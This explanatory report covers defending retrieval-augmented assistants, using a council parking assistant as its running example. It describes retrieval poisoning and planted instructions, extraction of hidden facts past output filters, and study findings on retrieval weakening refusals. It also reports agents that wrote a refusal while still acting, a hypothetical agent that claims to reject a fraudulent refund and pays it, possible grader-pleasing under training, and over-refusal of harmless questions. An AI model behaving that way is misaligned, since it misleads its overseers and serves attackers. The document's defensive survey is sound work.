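Anyone who can get text into a corpus can plant false statements to change the answers, or instructions meant for the model to follow. An operator can reduce this risk by controlling who adds documents and recording where each one came from. The council could index only pages that named staff have approved, and leave out residents' comments and uploaded files. A service that searches the open web can't control who publishes there, so it has to estimate how far to trust each source.

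Researchers disagree about whether search rankings are reliable enough to help decide how much to trust a page. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to pages that rank highly, because search engines have spent more than two decades making their rankings hard to manipulate. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker can manipulate both rankings and dates. The second assumption is safer for an operator whose own search tool has no protection against manipulation.

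Xiang and colleagues rely on a majority instead. In an ordinary RAG system, a single planted passage can affect the whole answer. Their system splits the passages into groups of one or more and has the model answer from each group separately. It then counts the keywords in those answers and writes a final answer from the most common ones, without going back to the passages. If ten passages produce ten separate answers, one planted passage can corrupt only one of them.

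The method reduced the success rate of two known types of attack from over 90% to about 10%. On one set of questions about recent news, it was 71% accurate without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. The team also proved that the method would answer 38% of the questions correctly whatever an attacker wrote, as long as the number of planted passages stayed within a set limit. Most of the tests used a small limit, such as one passage in ten.

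Majority voting helps only if passages with the right answer outnumber the planted ones. Irrelevant passages don't count. If the refund charge appears on only one council page, a single planted passage is enough for a tie, even if the retriever also returns eight genuine pages about parking zones. Many organisations try to publish each fact only once, which is good practice but means the correct passage can't outnumber a planted one. Voting also fails when most of the genuine pages are out of date, and it can miss answers that depend on combining facts from separate groups of passages.

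Shen and colleagues use the majority to choose documents rather than to write the answer. Their system answers from each document separately, checks every pair of answers for contradictions and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. In their example, an attacker has corrupted two of five documents, and two sets tie for largest: documents 1, 2 and 3, and documents 1, 2 and 5. The system picks the first set because document 3 ranks higher than document 5, and the model writes the final answer from the full text of the three chosen documents.

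If the contradiction check is perfect, this method keeps all the honest documents and no others, as long as the honest ones are in the majority. For an imperfect check, the team's proof covers attacks on at most a fifth of the documents, and only if the check's error rates are low enough. The contradiction model the team used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. The method also takes more computing, since 20 documents require 20 separate answers and 190 comparisons before the final answer. More recent work such as *PRA-RAG* (2026) still depends on a majority, but looks for it among numerical summaries of groups of texts.

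Instructions planted in retrieved documents need a separate defence. The system should treat retrieved text as data and never as instructions. This is hard to enforce because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the documents as one stream of text. Labelling the documents as untrusted, or training the model to ignore instructions in them, makes it less likely to follow planted instructions but cannot rule this out.

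Operators can set firmer limits outside the model. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a gate between a model and its tools that checks every proposed action against fixed permissions. If a transaction record contains an order to send money to an attacker, the model may propose the transfer, but the order cannot change the permissions. In controlled tests, the gate blocked every unauthorised action and allowed the legitimate ones. If the council let its assistant issue refunds, a similar gate could allow payments only to the account that paid for the permit. The gate would not stop the assistant from giving false answers, so the council would still need to control what goes into the corpus.

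### Checking permissions before the model reads anything

Suppose the council opens the assistant to its staff and adds personnel files and parking appeals to the corpus. A retriever ranks passages by relevance, so when a parking officer asks about a colleague's sick leave, the colleague's file is likely to come first. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define the documents that a system may safely retrieve as

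{d : relevance(q, d) > θ and permission(u, d) = permit}

where q is the question, d a document, u the user and θ the minimum relevance. A document has to meet both conditions, however relevant it is.

One test of permission checks used 300 artificial documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal teams. When users from one team searched for another's material, a system without the checks returned forbidden text in 98% to 100% of attempts. With the checks, it returned none and took about 19 milliseconds longer, a small delay when the model needs several seconds to answer. The checks also worked against 90 questions written to trick the system into ignoring its rules, because a question's wording doesn't affect the user's permissions. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) builds on the same idea with a gate that applies an accountable authority's policy without reading the request.

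Ideally, the search should skip forbidden documents. If software searches everything and then removes what the user may not see, it can run out of results. Arceo and Narsing found that such a filter leaked nothing, but the share of relevant, permitted passages in the top five fell from 100% in a corpus of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000, because forbidden passages had taken up nearly all the places. In a similar experiment on stored AI memories, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found that checking permissions before ranking kept out all forbidden items without reducing recall. Without the checks, 82% of the texts assembled for the model contained at least one forbidden item.

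A filter on the finished answer comes too late, because the model has already used the confidential text and can give the same facts in other words. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that removed any phrase matching a run of eight words in a protected document. It eliminated long verbatim copies, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. After one question, the figure was only 3.3%, so a single-question test would have made the filter look much safer than it was. Only 11 of the 118 studies of RAG defences that the team reviewed let the attacker ask several questions and adapt.

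Checks at retrieval depend on correct labels. When 12.5% of documents had no permission label and the system let unlabelled documents through, Liu and colleagues again found verbatim copying, at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%. An operator can avoid this failure by blocking every unlabelled document, although staff will then lose access to some harmless pages until somebody labels them. Permissions also do not protect against planted orders, because these can be in documents that everyone is allowed to read (*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026).

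### Removing personal data

Some personal data does not need to be in the corpus. The public assistant can explain how to appeal a parking fine without reading residents' appeals, so the council should leave those appeals out of the corpus. If the council wants staff to be able to search past appeals for similar cases, it can remove names, addresses and vehicle registrations first.

In *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) compared removing personal data from documents with removing it from finished answers. They tested six methods on 800 news articles, company emails and court cases. The methods included deleting personal details, replacing them with labels such as "PERSON", and inventing substitutes. The balance between privacy and usefulness depended on where the data was removed. Answers stayed more useful with simple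 labels than when a language model invented substitutes or rewrote the text.

Removing personal details from documents before the model receives them prevents a cleverly worded question from extracting those details. But it can also make the documents harder to find. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which removing names and similar details reduced retrieval performance by up to 35%. The remaining text may also be enough to identify someone, as when an appeal omits the person's name but describes the only wheelchair user on a particular street.

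Deleting a document may not remove all of its data. Liu and colleagues describe research on search indexes that mark embeddings as deleted but keep them in storage, where an attacker with access could partly reconstruct the original text. If a resident asks the council to erase an appeal, staff need to delete the document and its passages, then rebuild the index.

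## Does retrieval make a model safer or less safe?

If the council has cleared its corpus of outdated pages, planted text and personal data, and has chosen a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, it could reasonably expect safe answers. If somebody asks how to forge a disabled person's parking permit, the model should refuse, and no page in the corpus would help with the forgery. Retrieval might even make the assistant safer than the model alone, because it would answer from vetted pages instead of whatever the model picked up in training.

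Experiments since 2025 have mostly contradicted this expectation. Retrieval often makes a model more willing to answer harmful questions, sometimes when every retrieved page is harmless. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, and researchers disagree about the cause.

### Harmful answers from harmless pages

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered once without documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled each response safe or unsafe. Llama-3-8B refused nearly every question without documents, but adding them raised its share of unsafe responses from 0.3% to 9.2%. The number of risk categories in which it gave unsafe responses rose from 7 to all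 16 in the study. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the paragraphs made almost no difference.

The obvious suspect is Wikipedia, which has articles on malware and much else that could help someone do harm. To check, the team had two models judge the retrieved paragraphs, and counted a set of five as harmful if both models flagged the same paragraph. Only 5.3% of the sets were harmful. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for five of the eleven models:

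| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate breaks down as

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

so 81.8% of its unsafe responses came from harmless documents. That figure is high mainly because harmless documents were so common. A harmful set was four times as likely to produce an unsafe response when it did turn up. Still, if an operator could remove every harmful paragraph from the corpus, the rate would fall only to about 7.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, which shows that the effect isn't inevitable.

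The researchers read a sample of the unsafe responses the model gave when the documents were harmless, and noticed two patterns. In some, the model repurposed information from the documents. For example, given a text on why people deny climate change and how to counter them, it wrote a speech promoting denial. In others, it added harmful material from its own training, although it was told to use only the documents and did not reveal the same material without them.

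An and colleagues suspect a gap in safety training. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions that arrive alone, and they think a model handles summarising five encyclopedia paragraphs as a different task, drawing on all the knowledge it has stored to give a helpful answer. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that a single paragraph changed a model's behaviour and more paragraphs changed it further.

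Prompts optimised to break a model without retrieval mostly failed once retrieved documents were present. Prompts optimised with documents present worked better, so an operator shouldn't rely on retrieved documents for protection.

All eleven models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The definition of "unsafe" was also broad enough to include tailored financial advice and unauthorised legal practice, and the researchers acknowledge that an assistant built on a collection of statutes may be right to answer legal questions.

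### When "not in the documents" passes for a refusal

Gemma-7B seemed to become slightly safer when given harmless documents. To find out why, the team gave the models 445 harmless questions with paragraphs containing the answers. Gemma declined to answer 22.2% of them and got only 42.5% right, while every other model declined fewer than 5% and got at least 63.6% right. Gemma often wrongly treated the paragraphs as irrelevant, and this poor reading made it look safe on harmful questions.

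Safety scores hide this problem because they usually record only whether a response is harmful. "I can't help with forging permits" is a refusal, and "The documents do not contain this information" is an abstention, but both count as safe:

safe responses = refusals + abstentions + harmless answers

A refusal depends on the request and should hold whatever the search finds, whereas an abstention depends on the documents. Suppose the council's assistant has been abstaining when people ask about forging permits, and the council then adds a manual that teaches its fraud investigators how to spot a fake. The manual describes the permit's security features, so the assistant now has the information it lacked. It could start giving harmful answers without any change to the model.

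An operator can guard against this by counting the two kinds of reply separately, and by testing harmful requests with documents that contain the answer. If the model still declines, it is probably because the request is harmful.

Abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety are distinct but connected behaviours inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a shared commitment to decline, which then takes a different form depending on the reason. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly edited the internal activations of three models to make them abstain less often, and found that the models also answered harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Ordinary training may not have the same effect, but an operator who trains an assistant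 to abstain less should still retest its refusals.

### Documents with and without the answer

In the Bloomberg study, the search engine decided what each model received, so the topic of the documents, their length and the presence of the answer all varied together. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated them. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, and put 346 of these to five open models under four conditions:

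- no documents
- the article with all or part of the answer
- articles on the same topic that did not contain the answer
- random articles on harmless subjects, such as birds or botanical gardens

One measure was how often a response conveyed the specific harmful content that the question asked for:

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
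| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure whether the answer was correct. Three safety classifiers separately judged each response, which counted as harmful if at least two flagged it. The harm rates were lower than the figures in the table, partly because the classifiers did not flag some accurate descriptions of crimes and some instructions labelled as for educational purposes only. But the pattern was similar, with every model's harm rate highest when the answer was in the documents and lowest with random documents.

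Documents on the same topic as the question had mixed effects. Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as without documents, or less so. Phi-4 was slightly more harmful, though its rate stayed very low, and Qwen was clearly more harmful. Qwen refused outright when asked about a chemical weapon without documents. With articles on the same topic, it noted that they lacked the information but gave a list of steps anyway. With random articles, it stopped after noting that the information was missing.

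The classifiers often disagreed. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 when each was paired with ShieldGemma. On questions about fraud and scams, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of responses and ShieldGemma 0.2%, so a council worried about forged permits would learn almost nothing from ShieldGemma. The classifiers did broadly agree on which conditions were worse, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single harm rate.

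Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that models better at using documents to answer harmless questions tended to give fewer harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.70 when the answer was present. They had expected the opposite, which the case of Gemma-7B suggests. With only five models, this correlation could easily be chance.

The questions in this test had answers on Wikipedia, so most of the harmful responses contained only information that users could have read there. The test measures whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests. A failure to refuse is riskier for an operator whose corpus contains sensitive material that is not public. Ministral and Qwen also gave harmful answers about suicide and self-harm more often, and even information that is easy to find could harm a person in distress.

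### Why the two studies differ

Most unsafe responses in the Bloomberg study came from harmless documents, but in the later test, most models did not become more harmful when given documents that lacked the answer. The two studies tested different models, and there are at least two other likely reasons for the different results.

The studies define "harmless" differently. The Bloomberg team counted a paragraph as harmful only if two models agreed, so it may have counted paragraphs containing a useful part of the answer as harmless. *RAG-Safety-Bench* used a model to check every set of same-topic articles and kept only the sets that did not contain the information needed to answer.

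The other is the type of question. *RAG-Safety-Bench* contains requests for particular facts but not requests to write harmful content. A model can't supply a fact from memory if it doesn't know it, but it can write a speech denying climate change without any special information. The repurposing that the Bloomberg team saw would therefore rarely show up in the later test.

### Does it matter what the system retrieves?

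Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) go further than either study, claiming in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that the decline in safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". They tested five small or mid-sized models alone and as agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. On one collection of unsafe prompts, GPT-4o mini refused 96% alone and 85% with access to Wikipedia. The gap appeared at every size of Gemma 3 they tried, though it was much smaller in the larger versions. On a second collection of harmful tasks, Wikipedia access lowered the refusal rate from 82% to 24% for the 1-billion-parameter version and from 91% to 70% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

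Falling refusal rates can exaggerate the danger, since a model may answer a bad request in a harmless way. Llama 3.2 3B refused 98% of the requests in the first collection without retrieval and 86% with Wikipedia, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5. Adding safety reminders to the prompt brought its refusal rate back to 97%. The reminders did not help GPT-4o mini, which refused 76% with them.

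The claim about context rests on an experiment with Llama 3.2 3B. One version of the agent fetched a single document with a single search. Others searched up to four times and fetched ten documents each time, and one of these used search terms tuned to find the right pages more often. Most of the drop in safety came with the first document, and neither more documents nor better searching changed much. Every version searched for material related to the harmful prompt, so the experiment leaves open whether unrelated documents would have the same effect.

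Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, did vary the topic. They gave eight open models 320 harmful requests, each with a link to a real web page for the model to fetch, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Page | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| On the topic, arguing or warning against the act | 2.25 |
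| On the topic, helping with the act | 2.91 |

An unrelated page had almost no effect, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that content hardly matters. Surprisingly, pages with warnings made the models more harmful. One model refused to write a bomb threat until it fetched a page telling fire wardens how to evacuate a building, then wrote a detailed one. The harmful details in such responses were often not on the page, so the model must have supplied them. When the researchers masked the topic-specific words, the models refused again. This is good evidence for the Bloomberg team's idea that documents can lead a model to reveal what it already knows.

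Much of the average rise in the table comes from one family of models, however. Four of the eight models were versions of Qwen 2.5, and their scores rose by an average of 0.70 with a warning page, compared with 0.20 for the other four. Of the three models that *RAG-Safety-Bench* also tested, Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 1.97 to 2.90 with a warning page, while Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 1.76 to 1.93 and Gemma 3 12B did not rise. Qwen was also the outlier in the Ottawa researchers' test, so two teams using different questions and documents have found the same model unusually susceptible. Among closed models, the rise was 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models.

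Together, the experiments most strongly support the simplest explanation, that models pass on harmful information when the retrieved text contains it. Related text can also lead a model to output harmful information it learned in training, but this is a serious problem only for some models.

Unrelated text left harm at or below its original level in both tests, which is evidence against the idea that any added text weakens safety. However, the prompts in these tests told the models to base their answers on the documents, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* told them to use nothing else. A model given an article about birds and a question about explosives then has a good reason to abstain, so abstentions may partly explain the low harm scores. A fairer test would supply random documents and let the model use its own knowledge.

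How the text reaches the model matters a little. In the tests by Nawal and colleagues, the average score was 2.47 when software pasted the page into the prompt, as in the council's assistant, and 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request. It was 2.44 when the model fetched the page before receiving the harmful request. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already acted on.

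### When the model decides whether to search

A search agent writes its own queries and can choose not to search, which gives it an extra chance to refuse. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, measured how often models use that chance. Seven open models fetched a linked page for 7.8% to 89.9% of harmful requests, and for at least 95% of harmless requests to summarise the same pages. Three closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, fetched the page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests.

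Not fetching the page doesn't make a model safe, because it can answer from memory. The total has two parts:

P(harm) = P(fetch) · P(harm | fetch) + P(no fetch) · P(harm | no fetch)

Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. It gave a harmful response every time it fetched the page and 64.5% of the time when it did not, so about 67% of its responses were harmful overall. A tester who counted only the harmful responses that used the tool would have reported 7.8% and ranked it the safest model.

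A model's reply can also be misleading about what the model did. In about a third of the cases where a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal. Fetching a page does little damage, but if the council's assistant could issue refunds, it might tell someone it had rejected a fraudulent claim and pay it anyway. Operators need to check an agent's actions as well as its replies.

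### Training for safety and usefulness together

Developers often train search agents by rewarding correct answers. This can erode safety, because the most direct query for a harmful request is usually a harmful one. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, compared several versions of Qwen 2.5 7B on two collections of harmful prompts and a set of harmless trivia questions:

| Version | Harmful responses, collection 1 | Harmful responses, collection 2 | Trivia answers correct |
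|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 16.2% | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval for every question | 44.3% | 51.0% | 48.8% |
| Agent that chooses when to search | 29.1% | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Agent trained for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| Agent trained with SafeSearch | 2.2% | 0.2% | 54.9% |

Training for correct answers alone made the agent better at trivia and more harmful. The SafeSearch method mixes harmless questions, for which the agent earns a reward by answering correctly, with harmful prompts, for which the reward is

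−1.5 if the response is harmful, or its helpfulness score (1 to 4) if it is safe

The helpfulness score gives a bare refusal a smaller reward than a safe response that includes something useful, such as an explanation of the law. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed reward for any safe response, average helpfulness on the first collection fell from 2.69 to 1.81. The agent also receives a small reward for each safe query it writes and a small penalty for each unsafe one. Without the query rewards and penalties, harmful responses on the first collection rose from 2.2% to 8.9%.

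The result is impressive because the agent lost no accuracy on trivia and did slightly better on two sets of harder questions. It also gave far fewer harmful responses than the agent trained for correct answers did with simpler protections. Blocking unsafe queries reduced that agent's harmful responses only from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents reduced them only to 31.7%.

However, the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, supplied the safety rewards and graded the final responses, so the agent may partly have learned to produce responses that this model rates as safe. The method was also less effective on the 3-billion-parameter version, which still gave harmful responses to 14.3% and 15.0% of the prompts in the two collections. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains far less harmful material than the open web. In the same tests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen agent was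 hardly more harmful than the model alone even without safety training, so larger models may have less to gain from such training.

Other teams have had some success with different kinds of training. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, also found that training models to search made their queries less safe. Adding a penalty during training restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy. In the experiments on fetching, Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, without any tools. Three of these models fetched fewer pages for harmful requests and still used the tool normally for harmless ones, although some unsafe fetching remained.

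Whatever the method, testers need to include harmless questions paired with alarming documents. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found that harmful text among the retrieved documents can make a model refuse a harmless question, and that the effect varies by model and subject. For example, if the council's fraud investigators ask which security feature to check on a permit, the assistant may refuse because the page it retrieved from their own manual describes how people fake permits.

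## How do safety filters and policy checks work, and does retrieved text weaken them?

Operators often cannot retrain the model behind their assistant, but they can check what goes into it and what comes out. One such guardrail, the support check, tests only whether the documents back up an answer, and some supported answers still shouldn't reach the user.

Suppose a landlord asks the council's assistant, "I moved out of my flat six weeks ago and now let it to a tenant. Can I still get money back on my parking permit, and does it help with my tax?" The assistant replies:

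"Yes, you can get a refund for the months left. You can also deduct the permit from your rental income. If you have any trouble, you can ring Priya on 07700 900123."

A lenient support check could pass all three sentences. The refund page offers refunds, but residents must apply within 30 days of moving. A leaflet for landlords lists permits among deductible costs, but the council's rules forbid personal tax advice. A staff notice gives Priya's mobile number, but it is for colleagues only.

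Four other kinds of check could each catch some of this. The table shows what an operator might reasonably expect from each, not test results.

| | Late refund | Tax advice | Staff phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Miss it | Catch it only if the wording is on a list | Catch it |
| Trained classifier | Misses it | May catch it as financial advice | May catch it as a privacy violation |
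| Model that reads the council's policy | May catch it if the policy includes the deadline | Should catch it | Should catch it if the policy mentions staff numbers |
| Logic check on the refund rules | Should catch it | Ignores it | Ignores it |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule looks for particular words or patterns. To find UK mobile numbers, the council could search for "07" followed by nine more digits, with or without spaces. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes such rules as nearly free to run and perfectly repeatable, but unable to catch anything their patterns do not literally contain. The council's search would therefore miss a number written out in words.

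Topics are much harder to detect than formats. If the council blocked every answer containing the word "tax", it would lose its answers about council tax and still miss the advice to the landlord, which never uses the word. Adding "deduct" to the list would catch that advice, but also harmless sentences about the charge the council deducts from refunds.

Fixed rules are easy to change. Staff edit the list, run it on last month's answers to see what it would have blocked, and start using it the same day.

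### Trained classifiers

Developers can instead train a model on many examples labelled harmful or harmless, so that it responds to meaning as well as wording. Meta's Llama Guard, a well-known safety filter of this kind, is a language model whose prompt contains a list of hazard categories and a conversation. It replies either "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the categories violated if the text is unsafe. Llama Guard 3 follows a list from the industry consortium MLCommons, which covers hazards such as violent crime, fraud, hate, weapons, self-harm and specialised advice. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) gave the model a list of 16 categories, including tailored financial advice and privacy violations.

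No hazard list contains the council's refund deadline, so a classifier has no basis for flagging the late refund. An operator can add a category to the list in the prompt, but *TRACE* (2026), which compares safety filters, classes all five Llama Guard models it covers as not supporting user-defined categories. Making a new category work reliably probably requires new labelled examples and further training.

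Trained classifiers do well on the harms they were built to catch. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a company that sells filters, tested 33 filters from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. Their test of filters on answers used 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless question-answer pairs. Qwen3Guard, a trained classifier with 8 billion parameters, caught 95.8% of the harmful answers with no false positives, taking 0.13 seconds per answer. GPT-5.2, a general model prompted to judge harm, caught 95.4%, also with no false positives, but took 1.12 seconds per answer. Across all the systems, classifiers were about five times as fast as general models.

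These scores are probably higher than a council would get, because the team left out borderline cases. The makers of a test can also favour one filter without meaning to. In an early run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, far ahead of the others, and the team noticed that another Mistral model had written many of the test questions. After a different model paraphrased those questions, its score fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much. An operator should therefore also test filters on real questions from its own users.

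Safety filters with similar overall flagging rates can catch quite different things. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three classifiers, which agreed only moderately. Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of all responses and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 16.9%. But on questions about cyberattacks, Llama Guard flagged 24.0% and ShieldGemma 4.2%, while on questions about assault, Llama Guard flagged 8.2% and ShieldGemma 26.0%. ShieldGemma may flag few responses about cyberattacks because it tests for only four kinds of harm: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. The researchers advise choosing a filter that matches the application's risks and, where possible, using more than one.

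### Models that read a written policy

The council's own rule bans the assistant from giving tax advice, except that it may explain council tax discounts. A policy-reading model receives such rules as ordinary text each time it judges an answer, so staff change the policy by editing the text. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls this approach "policy-as-prompt" and describes it as dominant.

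In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them when a subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when the operator has too few examples to train one, or when a clear explanation matters more than speed. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3% of test items correctly under every one of several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. The policy-reading model that OpenAI itself uses is too slow to check everything, so faster classifiers first select the content for it to check.

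*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a later test by researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, shows where these models struggle. The researchers wrote 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies contain about 16 rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules, and the hardest rewrites all the rules using invented concepts that could not have been in any model's training data. The models had to list exactly the rules that each conversation broke, usually about six.

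| Exact list correct | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The scoring is much stricter than most operators need. A model that finds five of six broken rules gets no credit, even though finding one is enough to block the answer. Still, gpt-oss-safeguard's drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is a strong reason not to give it a long policy full of exceptions. Checking one rule at a time solves much of the problem, but it requires a separate model call for each rule. Operators would also have to organise the relevant context for each rule in advance, as the researchers did.

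Many errors came from matching keywords. GPT-5.5 sometimes attributed a statement to the chatbot when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. This could easily happen with source-based answers because they quote a lot. For example, the answer "Some websites say landlords can deduct permits, but the council cannot advise you" follows the council's rule but might still fail the check.

Judging the same text twice can also give different verdicts. Mazza and Levi, of the company Plurai, try to avoid this by having a strong model turn the policy into a small program once, in advance. For the council, one question could be "Does this answer say how to treat a cost for tax?" and another "Is it about the user's own situation?" A cheap model answers each question, and ordinary code blocks the answer if both are true. During development, a second process keeps writing examples that the program is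 likely to get wrong. On four policy tasks, such programs had the best accuracy in most comparisons, came close to frontier reasoning models and gave much more stable verdicts. Staff can also see which question led to a block. The method's weak point is that a strong model, not a person, labels the new examples, so any misreading of the policy is built into the program.

### Translating a policy into logic

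Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a different kind of policy check called Automated Reasoning checks. The operator uploads a document, and language models turn its rules into formulas. The council's refund rules might become

daysSinceMove > 30 ⇒ not refundDue

daysSinceMove ≤ 30 and fullMonthsLeft ≥ 1 ⇒ refundDue

where ⇒ means "if the left side is true, so is the right". When the landlord's question and the draft answer arrive, language models translate them into the same terms. The question becomes daysSinceMove = 42, and the answer becomes refundDue = true. A solver, which is a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, then compares the two. The upper rule proves that no refund is due, so the claim is invalid.

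AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists the possible results and suggests a response to each. Applied to the council, the main ones are:

| Result | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the claim | The resident moved 20 days ago and has two full months left | Show the answer |
| Invalid | The rules disprove the claim | The resident moved 42 days ago | Rewrite or block it |
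| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | The resident gave no date | Ask for the date, or add the condition to the answer |
| Impossible | The facts contradict the rules or one another | The resident reports two different moving dates | Check the question, then the rules |
| Ambiguous | The translating models disagree | "I'm out at the end of the month" | Ask the resident, or define the terms better |

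The method is most useful when several conditions interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* gives the example of a park with a $50 entry fee, a low-season price, a discount for older visitors and credits that cost 60 cents each and count as a dollar. A visitor over 65 has $35.40 to spend in the low season, and a chatbot says that this is not enough. Without credits, the visitor would pay $35.75. But the check found that buying 15 credits brings the total, with tax and a smaller discount, to just under $35.34. Two Claude models with extended reasoning had accepted the chatbot's answer.

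The solver makes no mistakes of logic, but the translation it works from can be wrong. To reduce this risk, three language models translate each answer independently, and by default all three must agree. The translation of the policy can also fail. One airline's refund policy first said that people who did not take a flight that operated could not get a refund, and listed exceptions later. The software turned the first statement into an absolute rule, so the check wrongly reported a contradiction in a correct answer about a passenger who had been denied boarding. The council would have the same problem if visitors' permits had their own deadline on another page.

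Amazon's claims for the product need careful reading. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues, the figure above 99% is soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

The system checked 563 answers three times each and approved a wrong answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions, for a soundness of 99.4%. It also approved correct answers in only 169 of 1,131 decisions, or 14.9%. A check that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, as the team acknowledges in more general terms. The share of approvals that were wrong is more useful to a resident, and it was 10 out of 179, or 5.6%. When an ordinary LLM judge was called three times and all three calls had to approve, 32.4% of the correct answers passed, and 7.6%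 of the answers that passed were wrong. The logic check's approvals were more reliable, but by less than its 99.4% soundness suggests.

In that comparison, nobody had corrected the automatically translated policies. After people spent several hours correcting the airline's policy, the check approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from 2. The test was small, and the team had run some of the same cases while making the corrections. Since June 2026, operators have been able to automate part of this work. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), they can write test questions and let the software work out which changes would make the policy pass. Someone should still read the changed rules, because a rule can pass every test and still misstate the policy.

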